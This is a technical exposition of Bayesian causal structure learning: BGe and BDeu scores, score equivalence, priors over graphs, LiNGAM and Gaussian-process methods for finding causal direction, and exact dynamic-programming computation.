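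The data affect the score mainly through the determinants. In the factor for variable $j$, the ratio $|R_{\mathrm{pa}(j)\cup\{j\}}|/|R_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}|$ is the sum of squared residuals from a regression of that variable on its parents, slightly modified by the prior. The formula raises this ratio to a power close to $-n/2$, so parents that predict the variable well greatly increase the score.

The remaining terms contain the penalty for extra arrows. Take two variables, with $T$ the identity matrix, $\alpha_w = 4$, sample means equal to the prior guess and sample variances of 1. Dividing the marginal likelihood of X→Y by that of the graph without an arrow gives these values for 100 cases:

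| Sample correlation | Marginal likelihood with the arrow ÷ without |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 7.7 |

The penalty for adding the arrow comes from averaging the likelihood over slopes, many of which fit the data badly. At a sample correlation of 0.2, a conventional test at the 5% level would barely reject independence, yet the graph without the arrow still has twice the marginal likelihood of the graph with it.

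Anyone reusing old software should check which version of the formula it uses. The 1995 version had the wrong exponents and defined $S$ as the sample variance. Kuipers and colleagues report that its exponents penalise a variable with $k$ parents by an extra factor of about $n^k$, which substantially biases the score towards sparse graphs. They warn that early results probably contain this bias and that old code may still have it. They also corrected the 2002 version, which selected matrix elements incorrectly and behaved inconsistently on simulated data.

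### BDeu and a prior that only looks neutral

For discrete variables, the parameters are the probabilities of a variable's values given each combination of its parents' values. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like imaginary counts added to the real ones. According to *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018), the Dirichlet is the only prior for categorical data that meets the conditions for splitting the score into local factors.

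The BDeu score spreads $\alpha$ imaginary cases evenly, so a variable with $r$ values and $q$ combinations of parent values gets an imaginary count of $\alpha/(rq)$ in each cell (*Learning networks determined by the ratio of prior and data*, 2012). BDeu is a special case of Heckerman and colleagues' BDe score, which distributes the imaginary cases according to a prior network that the user supplies.

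Setting every imaginary count to 1, as some early researchers did, isn't score equivalent, although it seems just as neutral. Suppose X and Y take the values 0 and 1, and the data contain two cases, first (X = 1, Y = 1) and then (X = 1, Y = 0).

| Prior | Marginal likelihood of X→Y | Marginal likelihood of Y→X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every count 1 | 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 | 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24 |
| BDeu, α = 4 | 3/10 × 1/6 = 1/20 | 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/20 |

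With all prior counts equal to 1, two cases can be enough to favour X→Y over Y→X by 4 to 3, although either graph can produce any joint distribution of X and Y. The preference arises because the imaginary data are inconsistent, with two cases for the cause and four for the effect. BDeu removes this inconsistency by giving both variables four imaginary cases.

The number of imaginary cases still matters, and Heckerman and colleagues describe it as a gain control, since a smaller number lets the data move the result away from the prior network more quickly. They tested BDe on simulated data from a 36-variable network for managing ventilators in intensive care, using prior networks they had deliberately corrupted. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate number, because a larger one gave too much weight to the errors in the prior network and a smaller one made too little use of the knowledge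 in it.

### Which priors give score equivalence

Geiger and Heckerman prove score equivalence from five assumptions. The first two are global parameter independence and modularity of the priors. The third extends modularity to the form of the mechanisms, so a variable with the same parents in two graphs has the same kind of equation in both. The last two are that all complete DAGs can represent the same distributions and that a smooth one-to-one map connects their parameters.

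Under these assumptions, the parameter prior for one complete DAG determines the parameter prior for every other DAG, and all equivalent DAGs have the same marginal likelihood. Linear Gaussian models and unrestricted discrete models can satisfy these assumptions, but models with logistic mechanisms cannot. If every variable in a triangle depends on its parents through a logistic curve, reversing an arrow changes the set of distributions the graph can produce, and data can then distinguish graphs with the same independencies.

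For linear Gaussian models with at least three variables, Geiger and Heckerman also prove that the normal-Wishart distribution is the only prior that satisfies the assumptions. (With two variables, the same conclusion requires further independence conditions.) So an analyst who wants independent mechanisms and score equivalence must use a normal-Wishart prior and can choose only its parameters $\nu$, $T$, $\alpha_\mu$ and $\alpha_w$.

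To see why the assumptions are so restrictive, consider $Y = wX + \varepsilon$, and write $v_X$ for the variance of X, $v_\varepsilon$ for the noise variance and $V = w^2v_X + v_\varepsilon$ for the resulting variance of Y. The reverse model, $X = w'Y + \varepsilon'$, produces the same distribution if its parameters are

$$\gamma(w, v_X, v_\varepsilon) = \left(\frac{w\,v_X}{V},\; V,\; \frac{v_X v_\varepsilon}{V}\right)$$

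in the order slope, variance of the cause, noise variance of the effect. Each of the new parameters depends on all three old ones. If the two mechanisms are independent under the prior for X→Y, this translation will normally make them dependent for Y→X. The normal-Wishart prior is the exception. In the two-variable BGe example, it makes the slope normal with a variance equal to the noise variance, and gives the two variances inverse-gamma distributions whose shape parameters differ by exactly one half. Few people would arrive at that by writing down whatever seemed plausible for each mechanism.

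The theorem allows other priors to give score equivalence too. If we put any prior on the covariance matrix and translate it into a prior on the slope and variances for each direction, X→Y and Y→X will get equal scores. But the mechanisms would then generally be dependent under the prior, so the product formula would no longer apply.

If arrows stand only for independencies, two equivalent graphs are the same hypothesis, so they must have equal scores. Heckerman and colleagues observe that this argument fails when arrows stand for causes, because "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" are then different hypotheses. Equal scores are then an assumption, though one they found reasonable in many domains. It suits an analyst who knows nothing about the mechanisms that would favour either direction. But if a biologist knows how strongly a certain protein usually acts on its targets, a score-equivalent prior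 would leave that knowledge out.

Most Bayesian methods used in practice are score equivalent, according to *Order-based Structure Learning without Score Equivalence* (2022). The paper calls the benefit of averaging over equivalent graphs "often merely theoretical", because sampling algorithms move slowly through large equivalence classes. It proposes adding identifiability conditions instead, so that the posterior probability of each class tends to concentrate on one member. The next section covers this approach.

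### Uniform over graphs or uniform over classes

The prior over graphs, $p(G)$, also has to come from somewhere. A uniform prior over DAGs gives each equivalence class a probability proportional to its size, and so favours large classes. The alternative is to give every class the same probability. For three variables, the two choices compare as follows:

| Type of class | Number of classes | DAGs in each | Probability of each class, uniform over DAGs | Probability of each class, uniform over classes |
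| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No arrows | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| One arrow | 3 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Two arrows, no collider | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Collider | 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Triangle | 1 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

In the previous section's example, the posterior probabilities were 0.6 for the collider, 0.3 for the class of three DAGs and 0.1 for the empty graph. If the analyst started from a uniform prior over DAGs and now switches to a uniform prior over classes, they must divide each probability by the number of DAGs in its class and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125.

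This choice of prior affects only the uncertainty from limited data. The two priors give odds between two classes that differ by a fixed factor, here three, and with enough data the evidence outweighs any such factor. Graphs within a class stay equally probable under both priors if the analyst divides each class's probability evenly among them.

If arrows represent only independencies, Heckerman and colleagues say one should score equivalence classes rather than single DAGs. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) develops such a method for categorical data and notes that working with classes guarantees score equivalence. If arrows represent causes, a class of six DAGs contains six different causal hypotheses, so it is reasonable to give it more prior probability than a class of one. The uniform prior over DAGs is therefore easier to defend in causal work, but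 it has two awkward consequences.

A uniform prior over graphs puts most of its probability on dense graphs. *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2017) notes that as the number of variables grows, the probability that an arrow joins any two of them approaches one half. With 50 variables, that means about 600 arrows on average, far more than most researchers would expect in a real system.

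The prior probability that X and Y are independent also depends on which other variables are in the data set. With only X and Y, one of the three DAGs makes them independent, so a uniform prior over DAGs gives independence a probability of 1/3. *A Bayesian Approach to Constraint Based Causal Inference* (2012) shows that adding a third variable lowers this to 6/25, even though we have learned nothing new about X and Y.

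An expert can supply a more informative prior. Heckerman and colleagues suggest starting from the expert's best guess at the graph and multiplying the weight of any other graph by $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, for each difference in the variables' lists of parents. Reversing an arrow usually counts as two differences, because one variable loses a parent and another gains one. If the guess is A→C→B and $\kappa$ is 0.1, the fork A←C→B gets a weight of 0.01 relative to the guess, and A←C←B gets 0.0001. The guessed chain then has 99% of the class's probability. With a score-equivalent parameter prior, it keeps that 99% even after infinitely many observations, so the expert needs good grounds for the directions.

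### The limit for two linked Gaussian variables

What happens without score equivalence? *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* gives an exact answer for two Gaussian variables with unknown noise variances. The three possible graphs have equal prior probability, and each has a smooth prior on its parameters. Suppose that X really does cause Y, with parameters $\theta^* = (w, v_X, v_\varepsilon)$ and $w$ not zero. As the number of observations grows,

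$$P(X \to Y \mid D) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{v_X}{V}\cdot\dfrac{\pi_{Y\to X}(\gamma(\theta^*))}{\pi_{X\to Y}(\theta^*)}}$$

The two $\pi$ are the prior densities for the parameters in each direction. The rival's density is evaluated at $\gamma(\theta^*)$, the parameter values with which the rival produces the same data. The factor $v_X/V$ is the Jacobian of the translation $\gamma$, which corrects for how $\gamma$ stretches some regions of parameter space and shrinks others.

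In large samples, both directions fit equally well and have the same number of parameters, so the fit and the penalty cancel. Their scores then differ only in how much prior density each direction has at the true covariance matrix.

Suppose that X has variance 1 and $Y = X + \varepsilon$ with noise variance 1. In each direction, the analyst gives the slope a standard normal prior and both variances an exponential prior with mean 1. This treats the two directions alike, and it satisfies global parameter independence. The calculation then runs as follows:

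- The true parameters are (1, 1, 1), with prior density 0.242 × 0.368 × 0.368 ≈ 0.0327.
- The rival's parameters are (½, 2, ½), with prior density 0.352 × 0.135 × 0.607 ≈ 0.0289.
- The Jacobian is 1/2, so the odds against the true direction are ½ × 0.0289/0.0327 ≈ 0.44.
- The probability of the true direction tends to 1/1.44 ≈ 0.69.

The 0.69 is not even moderate evidence that X causes Y, because X→Y gets the same probability when the truth is the equivalent reverse model. In that model, Y has variance 2 and $X = \tfrac12 Y + \varepsilon'$ with noise variance ½, so the data have exactly the same distribution. The Jacobian is now 2 and the ratio of densities is inverted, so the odds against the true direction, Y→X, are 2 × 0.0327/0.0289 ≈ 2.27, which gives it probability 0.31.

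The paper explains that such limits can't be used to test direction, because whether the true graph's posterior probability ends up above or below one half depends on the true parameters, which the observer doesn't know. The limit of 0.69 means that if nature drew systems at random from this prior, 69% of those with this covariance matrix would have X as the cause. Few analysts who pick standard normal slopes for convenience believe that nature draws systems this way.

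Changing the unit of Y makes the problem plain. If the analyst keeps the same priors, the limits are:

| Scale of Y | Slope | Noise variance | Variance of Y | Limit for X→Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y divided by √2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Y as above | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Y multiplied by 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.97 |

Changing a variable's unit gives no information about causes, yet here it moves the posterior from equal probability for both directions to near certainty about one. With a BGe prior, the two densities always match after the Jacobian correction, so the posterior probability of each direction tends to ½ whatever the unit.

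*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* reports simulations with priors that were not score equivalent. The odds between the two directions settled at a constant, as the theorem predicts, and that constant favoured the wrong direction. The paper extends the result to more variables, where the posterior concentrates on the true equivalence class but the parameter priors determine how its members share the probability. Adding interventional data removes the ambiguity, as a later section explains.

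### How fast finite-sample uncertainty disappears

Finite-sample uncertainty goes to zero as the number of cases grows, but graphs with a missing arrow and graphs with a superfluous arrow become improbable at very different speeds. In the example with slope 1 and both variances 1, the graph without an arrow cannot produce the observed correlation. Its probability relative to X→Y is multiplied on average by $e^{-0.35}$, or about 0.7, with each case. After 100 cases, it is around $10^{-15}$.

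If X and Y are independent, graphs with an edge between them can still produce the true distribution when the slope is zero. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* proves that the posterior probability of these graphs shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Lungu, Shaska and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian causal discovery*, prove a more general version. They study linear models with any number of variables in which all noise terms have the same known variance. Under this assumption, the whole DAG is identifiable from observational data, so any uncertainty about it comes from limited data. They use a uniform prior over DAGs and independent normal priors on the slopes.

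The speed of convergence depends on whether an arrow could be added to the true graph without creating a cycle. If every pair of variables is already connected, the total probability of the wrong graphs falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-nD}$ for some constant $D > 0$. Otherwise, the gap between the true graph's probability and 1 shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

Two results about the posterior odds explain the difference. For a graph that lacks one of the true arrows or points it the wrong way, the logarithm of the odds against the true graph is about $-nD$. For a graph that has all the true arrows and one extra, it is

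$$\log\frac{p(G^{+} \mid D)}{p(G^{*} \mid D)} \approx -\tfrac12 \log n + \delta_n$$

where $G^*$ is the true graph, $G^+$ has the extra arrow, and $\delta_n$ is never negative once the sample is large. The first term is the penalty for the extra slope. With more data, the plausible values of that slope crowd around zero in a region whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the share of the prior inside that region shrinks with it. The term $\delta_n$ is the small improvement in fit that an extra slope always achieves by chance.

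Since $e^{-\frac12\log n} = 1/\sqrt n$, the penalty multiplies the odds of the extra arrow by 0.1 at $n$ = 100 and by 0.01 at $n$ = 10,000. A hundred times more data makes the extra arrow only ten times less probable. In the BGe example, the ratio at a sample correlation of zero likewise falls from 0.06 for 100 cases to 0.006 for 10,000. The odds of a graph without a needed arrow fall much faster. If $D$ were 0.05, they would be about 0.007 at 100 cases and $e^{-500}$ at 10,000.

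The slow rate comes from slopes close to zero, which are hard to tell from no arrow. Lungu and colleagues confirm this with a model in which every arrow has a slope of exactly 1. In that model, an extra arrow always makes a noticeable difference, and the probability of the wrong graphs falls roughly as $e^{-n/2}$ whatever the true graph is.

Their simulations show how large the gap is in practice. For a fully connected graph on three variables, 50,000 observations were plenty to show the exponential rate. For a three-variable graph with a single arrow, the posterior still put about 0.1% of its probability on other graphs after 15 million observations.

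The same slow process removes the unfaithful triangle from the previous section, whose direct effect exactly cancels an association. The triangle can reproduce the chain's distribution and has one more arrow, so with a smooth prior on its slopes, its posterior odds relative to the chain shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. Its probability goes to zero in the limit but may remain noticeable in samples of ordinary size.

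In large sparse graphs, the small probabilities of extra arrows add up. Suppose 50 variables have 50 true arrows, in the equal-variance model with 10,000 cases. The other 1,175 pairs are unconnected, and each could be joined by an arrow in at least one direction without creating a cycle. If each graph with one such extra arrow is about 0.01 times as probable as the true graph, then together these graphs are nearly twelve times as probable as the true graph, so the true graph's posterior probability is at most about 8%. Any particular false arrow still has a probability of only about 1%, so the probabilities of single arrows can be informative even when the probability of the whole graph is not. A prior that makes each additional arrow a hundred times less probable would reduce the factor of twelve to about 0.12. Achieving the same reduction with more data would take about 10,000 times as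 many cases.

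## Assumptions and priors that let observational data choose a direction

With a score-equivalent prior, the graphs in an equivalence class keep their relative probabilities no matter how many observations are collected. An analyst who can't run experiments can change this either by assuming that mechanisms have a restricted form that only one direction can match, or by allowing almost any mechanism and choosing a prior under which the two directions make different data sets probable. All the methods below assume that no unmeasured variable causes both X and Y.

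### Mechanisms that don't work in reverse

The simplest restriction is that the noise variances are equal. They need not be known, as they were in an earlier example. Suppose $Y = aX + \varepsilon$, where X and $\varepsilon$ are independent Gaussians with the same unknown variance $s^2$. In the reverse model, Y has variance $(1+a^2)s^2$ and the noise has variance $s^2/(1+a^2)$. These are equal only if $a = 0$, so the restriction rules out the reverse model whenever X affects Y. *Entropic Causal Inference* (Compton, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) credits Peters and Bühlmann with the result for graphs of any size.

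The result depends on the units. If $a$ and $s$ are both 1 and we halve the numbers for Y by using a larger unit, Y has variance ½ and its covariance with X is ½. The model $X = Y + \varepsilon'$ now fits perfectly, with noise variance ½, equal to the variance of Y. So the equal-variance assumption makes sense only if there is a reason to expect equal noise in the units used.

LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, doesn't have this problem. It keeps the equations linear but assumes that the noise is not Gaussian. Let X and $\varepsilon$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let $Y = X + \varepsilon$. Here is what happens if we try to write X as a linear function of Y plus independent noise:

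1. The slope must be ½, the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y. Any other slope leaves noise that is correlated with Y.
2. The noise is then $R = X - \tfrac12 Y = \tfrac12(X - \varepsilon)$.
3. R and Y are uncorrelated, because X and $\varepsilon$ have the same variance. If both were Gaussian, this would make R and Y independent, and the reverse model would fit perfectly.
4. With uniform variables, R and Y are not independent. If Y = 2, then X and $\varepsilon$ must both be 1, so R = 0. If Y = 0, R can be anything between −1 and 1.

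The reverse model requires the same noise distribution at every value of Y, so it can't produce these data. Even with the best slope and noise distributions, the reverse model's likelihood relative to the true model is multiplied by about 0.74 per case on average. After 100 cases, this likelihood ratio is around $5 \times 10^{-14}$. Under the LiNGAM assumption, uncertainty about the direction therefore comes from limited data.

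The Darmois-Skitovich theorem implies that R and Y can be independent only if X and $\varepsilon$ are both Gaussian, so the direction can be identified if either is non-Gaussian. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) extends this result to whole graphs and recovers every arrow and slope. For cases where only some of the noises are Gaussian, *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (Hoyer, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) gives exact graphical conditions under which two graphs remain indistinguishable.

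Additive noise models assume $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ can be nonlinear and $\varepsilon$ is independent of X. Apart from some special cases, including the linear Gaussian one, no additive noise model from Y to X fits the same distribution. For example, suppose X is spread evenly around zero and Y is $X^2$ plus a little noise. X is near 2 or −2 when Y = 4, but near 0 when Y = 0. A function of Y plus noise whose distribution doesn't depend on Y can't reproduce this pattern.

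In many real systems, a variable's causes affect the size of its noise as well as its mean. Chikahara (2026), in *Moment Matters*, models each variable as a mean function of some parents plus Gaussian noise scaled by a function of possibly different parents. Observational data identify two graphs, one for effects on means and one for effects on variances, if the mean functions are nonlinear, the scale functions are not constant, and both graphs fit one causal ordering. The method approximates a joint posterior over the two graphs. A drug designer could use it to look for proteins that make a target's activity less variable without changing its average.

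For categorical data, Compton and colleagues assume that the true mechanism needs little randomness. If X is the roll of a die and Y is whether it is even, X→Y needs no randomness, whereas Y→X needs 1.58 bits to choose among three faces. Both directions can always fit the data, so the method selects the one that needs less randomness, though they don't expect this to be right every time. Their theorem covers variables with many categories and holds for all but a vanishing fraction of possible mechanisms.

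### Bayesian versions of LiNGAM

Early LiNGAM methods returned one graph without a measure of its uncertainty. Hoyer and Hyttinen (2012), in *Bayesian Discovery of Linear Acyclic Causal Models*, compute a posterior instead. They standardise every variable to mean 0 and variance 1, give each slope a standard normal prior, and model the noise with a family that includes the Gaussian. One such family has density proportional to $\exp(-\alpha|e| - \beta e^2)$, and another is a mixture of Gaussians. They estimate the marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the integrand with a Gaussian curve centred at its peak. The score still has one factor per variable, so scoring every DAG on six variables takes only 192 factors.

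Hoyer and Hyttinen simulated pairs of variables with between 10 and 10,000 cases and varied how far the noise was from Gaussian. Their method did clearly better than ordinary LiNGAM in small samples. With Gaussian noise, it did about as well as methods that only try to find the equivalence class. Its probabilities were roughly calibrated, so graphs given a probability of 70% were correct about 70% of the time, though Hoyer and Hyttinen point out that calibration depends on how well the prior matches the simulated systems.

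With 5,000 cases and six variables, three of which had Gaussian noise, the two best graphs had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30. Switching to the other noise family, and from the Laplace approximation to sampling, changed these to 0.71 and 0.14. The ranking stayed the same, but the probabilities depended on modelling and computational choices that have little to do with causes.

*cyclinbayes* (Lee, Wong and Ni, 2026), an R package released in February 2026, replaces full enumeration with sampling. It models the noise as a mixture of Gaussians and gives the slopes a spike-and-slab prior. Each possible arrow is present with probability $\gamma$, which is itself unknown, and its slope is normally distributed if the arrow is present and exactly zero if absent.

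For acyclic graphs, the package integrates out the slopes and uses a collapsed Gibbs sampler, which redraws the remaining unknowns in turn from their distributions given the others. The integral is exact because the model is linear and Gaussian given the Gaussian component that produced each noise value. A separate sampler handles graphs with feedback. The package outputs probabilities for arrows, whole graphs and patterns such as A→B→C, and intervals for the direct effects. If the user wants a single graph, the package returns the sampled graph with the smallest average distance to the others, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

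### Flexible mechanisms and a prior that breaks the tie

Restrictions help only if real mechanisms satisfy them. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024) drop the restrictions and ask whether the prior can choose the direction instead. They call two causal models distribution-equivalent if they can produce the same set of joint distributions. If X→Y and Y→X are distribution-equivalent, their best-fitting versions fit any data set equally well, so maximum likelihood cannot choose between them.

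The tie can be broken by assuming independent causal mechanisms. In its basic form, this says that changing how the cause arises leaves the mechanism from cause to effect alone. Dhir and colleagues use a stricter form, in which learning the distribution of the cause tells us nothing about that mechanism. The prior for X→Y must then be separable:

$$\pi(P_X, P_{Y\mid X}) = \pi_X(P_X)\;\pi_{Y\mid X}(P_{Y\mid X})$$

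This is the previous section's global parameter independence, extended to mechanisms that have no finite list of parameters.

The parabola $Y = X^2$ shows why a separable prior favours X→Y. A flexible model for Y→X can reproduce the parabola by splitting X into two branches at $+\sqrt{Y}$ and $-\sqrt{Y}$, but the branches meet at Y = 0, exactly where the distribution of Y stops. If Y's distribution and the mechanism from Y to X were independent, this match would be a coincidence, so a separable prior gives it little probability. Under X→Y, the distribution of Y stops at 0 because $X^2$ cannot be negative.

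A marginal likelihood is a probability distribution over data sets, so a model that makes some data sets more probable must make others less so. Suppose only three joint distributions are possible, and either direction can produce all of them:

| True joint distribution | Prior probability if X→Y | Prior probability if Y→X | Posterior for X→Y after infinite data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\phi_1$ | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
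| $\phi_2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $\phi_3$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 |

Maximum likelihood ties in every row, but the marginal likelihoods tie only in the middle one.

Dhir and colleagues prove that two distribution-equivalent models can have equal marginal likelihoods for every data set only if each prior remains separable when translated into the other direction. The normal-Wishart prior meets this condition. They argue that the prior for their own flexible model doesn't, but one step of the argument relies on their judgement of what is "highly unlikely" rather than on a proof. Failing the condition guarantees only that some data sets will favour a direction, not that the direction will be correct.

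### The probability of error

To see how often the favoured direction is right, Dhir and colleagues assume that nature draws systems from the prior. If both directions are equally probable and the analyst picks the one with the higher marginal likelihood, then

$$P(\text{error}) = \tfrac12\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}\bigr)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two marginal likelihoods, which is half the sum of their absolute differences over all data sets. In the table, TV is ½(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the analyst is wrong 20% of the time, even with infinite data. If the two directions never produce the same data, as with LiNGAM, TV is 1 and the error is zero.

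Their main model is a Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM). It generates the effect as $Y = f(X, w)$ plus a little Gaussian noise, where $w$ is an unobserved standard normal variable and $f$ is drawn from a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth functions. Because $w$ passes through $f$, the overall noise in $Y$ can have almost any shape and can depend on $X$. From 100 data sets of 1,000 cases each, simulated from this model, they estimated the error probability at 0, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05.

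They then tested it on benchmark pairs that did not come from the model. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). Perfect ranking of the two directions scores 100, and guessing scores 50.

| Benchmark | LiNGAM | Additive noise | Best competing method | GPLVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed real and synthetic pairs | 57.8 | 43.7 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| Noise added or multiplied | 62.3 | 25.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
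| Random neural networks | 3.3 | 87.8 | 94.3 | 98.9 |
| Gaussian process functions | 72.2 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 89.3 |
| 99 real pairs (Tübingen) | 31.1 | 63.9 | 76.6 | 78.3 |

The GPLVM came first on four of the five benchmarks and scored 100 on a separate set of additive-noise data. LiNGAM scored 3.3, much worse than guessing, which can happen when a wrong restriction points consistently to the wrong causal direction.

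On the real pairs, though, the GPLVM's margin over the best competitor is small, and most of its success came from the marginal likelihood of the supposed cause. Using only that term, it scored 75.7, compared with 36.2 using only the term for the effect given the cause. So the prior's description of a typical cause mattered more there than its description of mechanisms.

In the previous section, changing the units changed which direction the posterior favoured. Dhir and colleagues avoid this by standardising both variables. A standardised linear Gaussian pair has the same form in both directions, with slope $\rho$ and noise variance $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. If both directions have the same prior, each keeps a probability of ½.

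### More variables and neural networks

Comparing two directions takes two marginal likelihoods, but 20 variables have too many possible graphs to compute one for each. Dhir, Sedgwick and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Bayesian Model Selection for Multivariate Causal Discovery*, replace the graph-by-graph comparison with a single optimisation with a model called CGP-CDE. Each variable is a Gaussian process function of all the others and an unobserved noise input. Each input has a number that controls how much the function varies with it, and a value of zero for another variable means no arrow from that variable. The algorithm adjusts these numbers to maximise an approximate marginal likelihood, with a penalty for cycles.

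In *Bayesian Model Selection for Multivariate Causal Discovery*, Dhir, Sedgwick and colleagues report that a version of their method that scores every graph separately made few errors on small problems. CGP-CDE did somewhat worse, which they attribute to the continuous approximation. It still beat the competing methods on random graphs with 50 variables and on simulated gene networks with 20. But it returns only the most probable graph it finds, so the user can't see whether the next-best graph was nearly as probable.

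Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, replace Gaussian processes with neural networks, which are cheaper on large samples. Their method, COMIC, picks the direction that gives the shorter description of the data. A network with parameters $\theta$ predicts the mean and spread of the effect from the cause, and the length of the description is

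$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

The first term measures how badly the network fits, and the second measures its complexity as the divergence of the fitted distribution $q$ from the prior. If $q$ is the true posterior of the parameters, $L$ equals the negative log marginal likelihood. Otherwise $L$ is larger, and the excess may differ between the two directions, so a difference in $L$ is not quite the log odds.

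COMIC made no errors on five of the simpler synthetic benchmarks and beat the GPLVM and the other methods on the Tübingen pairs. It describes the supposed cause with a standard normal distribution, which Tran and colleagues say may bias it towards "more Gaussian" causes. Since both variables are standardised, the description of the cause has the same length in both directions, so COMIC chooses between them only by the length of its description of the effect given the cause. In the GPLVM, that conditional part did worse than guessing on the real pairs.

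A posterior over formulas can also provide evidence of causal direction. In *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026) sample closed-form expressions for each variable and score a candidate cause by the fraction of sampled expressions that contain it. They report that this approach matches and often beats specialised methods, including on pairs of coupled nonlinear systems.

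### Does the confidence come only from the prior?

Mathematically, a preference between distribution-equivalent models comes from the prior, and no amount of data can correct it. In the table of three distributions, the 0.875 comes from the two prior columns alone.

Suppose the analyst's prior is wrong, and both directions actually produce the three distributions with frequencies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The joint distribution then carries no information about direction, and any method is right half the time. The analyst will still report a probability of 0.875 for one direction or the other in 80% of systems. Dhir and colleagues prove that the true error differs from the calculated error by at most the average, over the two directions, of the total variation distance between the model's distribution of data sets and nature's. Here the distances are 0.6 and 0, so the bound is 0.3, which equals the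 gap between the calculated error of 20% and the true error of 50%.

Growing confidence in one direction is also not evidence that the direction is correct, because the posterior can approach certainty as data accumulate even when the other direction could have produced the same distribution. The Gaussian posterior in the previous section settled at a constant, but this can happen in models with infinitely many parameters, where two priors can cover the same distributions and still have no typical draws in common.

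Hard restrictions have the same weakness. In the uniform example, Y could instead cause X through $X = \tfrac12 Y + R$, with R uniform between $-(1-|Y|/2)$ and $1-|Y|/2$. If Y has the same distribution as before, this system produces exactly the same data as $Y = X + \varepsilon$. LiNGAM rules it out by assumption, which amounts to giving it prior probability zero. Observations can refute the restriction if neither direction leaves independent noise, but can't confirm it when one direction does. Hoyer and Hyttinen accept this, and write that all causal discovery from observational data relies on "some principle of simplicity".

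A softer assumption may also be closer to the truth. In a well-known data set on protein signalling, the spread in the level of the protein ERK changes with the level of its cause, PKA. An additive noise model can't represent this, so its identifiability theorem doesn't apply, but the Gaussian process models above can fit it.

These probabilities are only as reliable as the prior, but an identifiability theorem also depends on assumptions. The theorem's advantage is that its assumption can be stated in one sentence, which a biologist can dispute. If the assumption holds, the details of the parameter priors stop mattering in large samples. With flexible mechanisms, those details still matter in large samples, and few biologists could say whether a given Gaussian process prior describes their proteins.

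More data from the same system can't correct such a prior, but data from other systems can, if experiments or background knowledge have already established which variable is the cause. The Tübingen pairs are data of this kind. The GPLVM's error was near zero in its own simulations, which would mean an AUC close to 100, but its AUC on the Tübingen pairs was 78.3. Its prior evidently captures something about real causes, but an analyst who trusted the simulated error rate would be far too confident.

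## Exact computation and Markov chain sampling of graphs

When the marginal likelihood has a closed form, as with the BGe score, comparing two graphs takes a fraction of a second. Summing over all graphs, as Bayes' rule requires, is harder. Exact methods can compute this sum for up to about 25 variables. For larger systems, analysts draw a sample of graphs by simulation, and the sample may miss plausible graphs.

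### Dynamic programming over subsets

With five variables, a program can compute the whole posterior by scoring all 29,281 DAGs and dividing each score by the total. It can then compute both entropy terms from that posterior.

Larger systems have too many DAGs to list, but they are still manageable because there are far fewer factors than graphs. Each of $d$ variables has $2^{d-1}$ possible parent sets, so 20 variables have about 10 million factors but about $2 \times 10^{72}$ DAGs. Koivisto and Sood found a way to exploit this in 2004, and *Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks of Moderate Size by Efficient Sampling* (He, Tian and Wu, 2015) describes it step by step.

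Put the variables in an order, causes first. If the variables in $U$ come before variable $i$, let $\alpha_i(U)$ be the sum of $i$'s factors over all parent sets inside $U$. Each variable's parents can be chosen independently of the others', so the product of these sums is the total score of all DAGs that fit the ordering. Now let $L(S)$ be the total over all orderings of the variables in a subset $S$. One of these variables must come last, so

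$$L(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i(S\setminus\{i\})\; L(S\setminus\{i\}), \qquad L(\emptyset) = 1$$

For A, C and B, the last step has three terms. One of them, $\alpha_B(\{A,C\})\,L(\{A,C\})$, covers both orderings that end in B, because the factor for B is the same whether A or C comes first.

The program stores $L(S)$ for every subset and $\alpha_i(U)$ for every variable and every set of other variables. There are $2^d$ subsets, each with up to $d$ candidates for the last place, so the running time grows like $d \cdot 2^d$ if the number of parents is capped. For 20 variables, the program goes through about a million subsets instead of $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. Memory is usually a tighter limit than running time. At eight bytes per number, the $\alpha$ table takes 3.4 gigabytes for 25 variables and 129 gigabytes for 30 variables.

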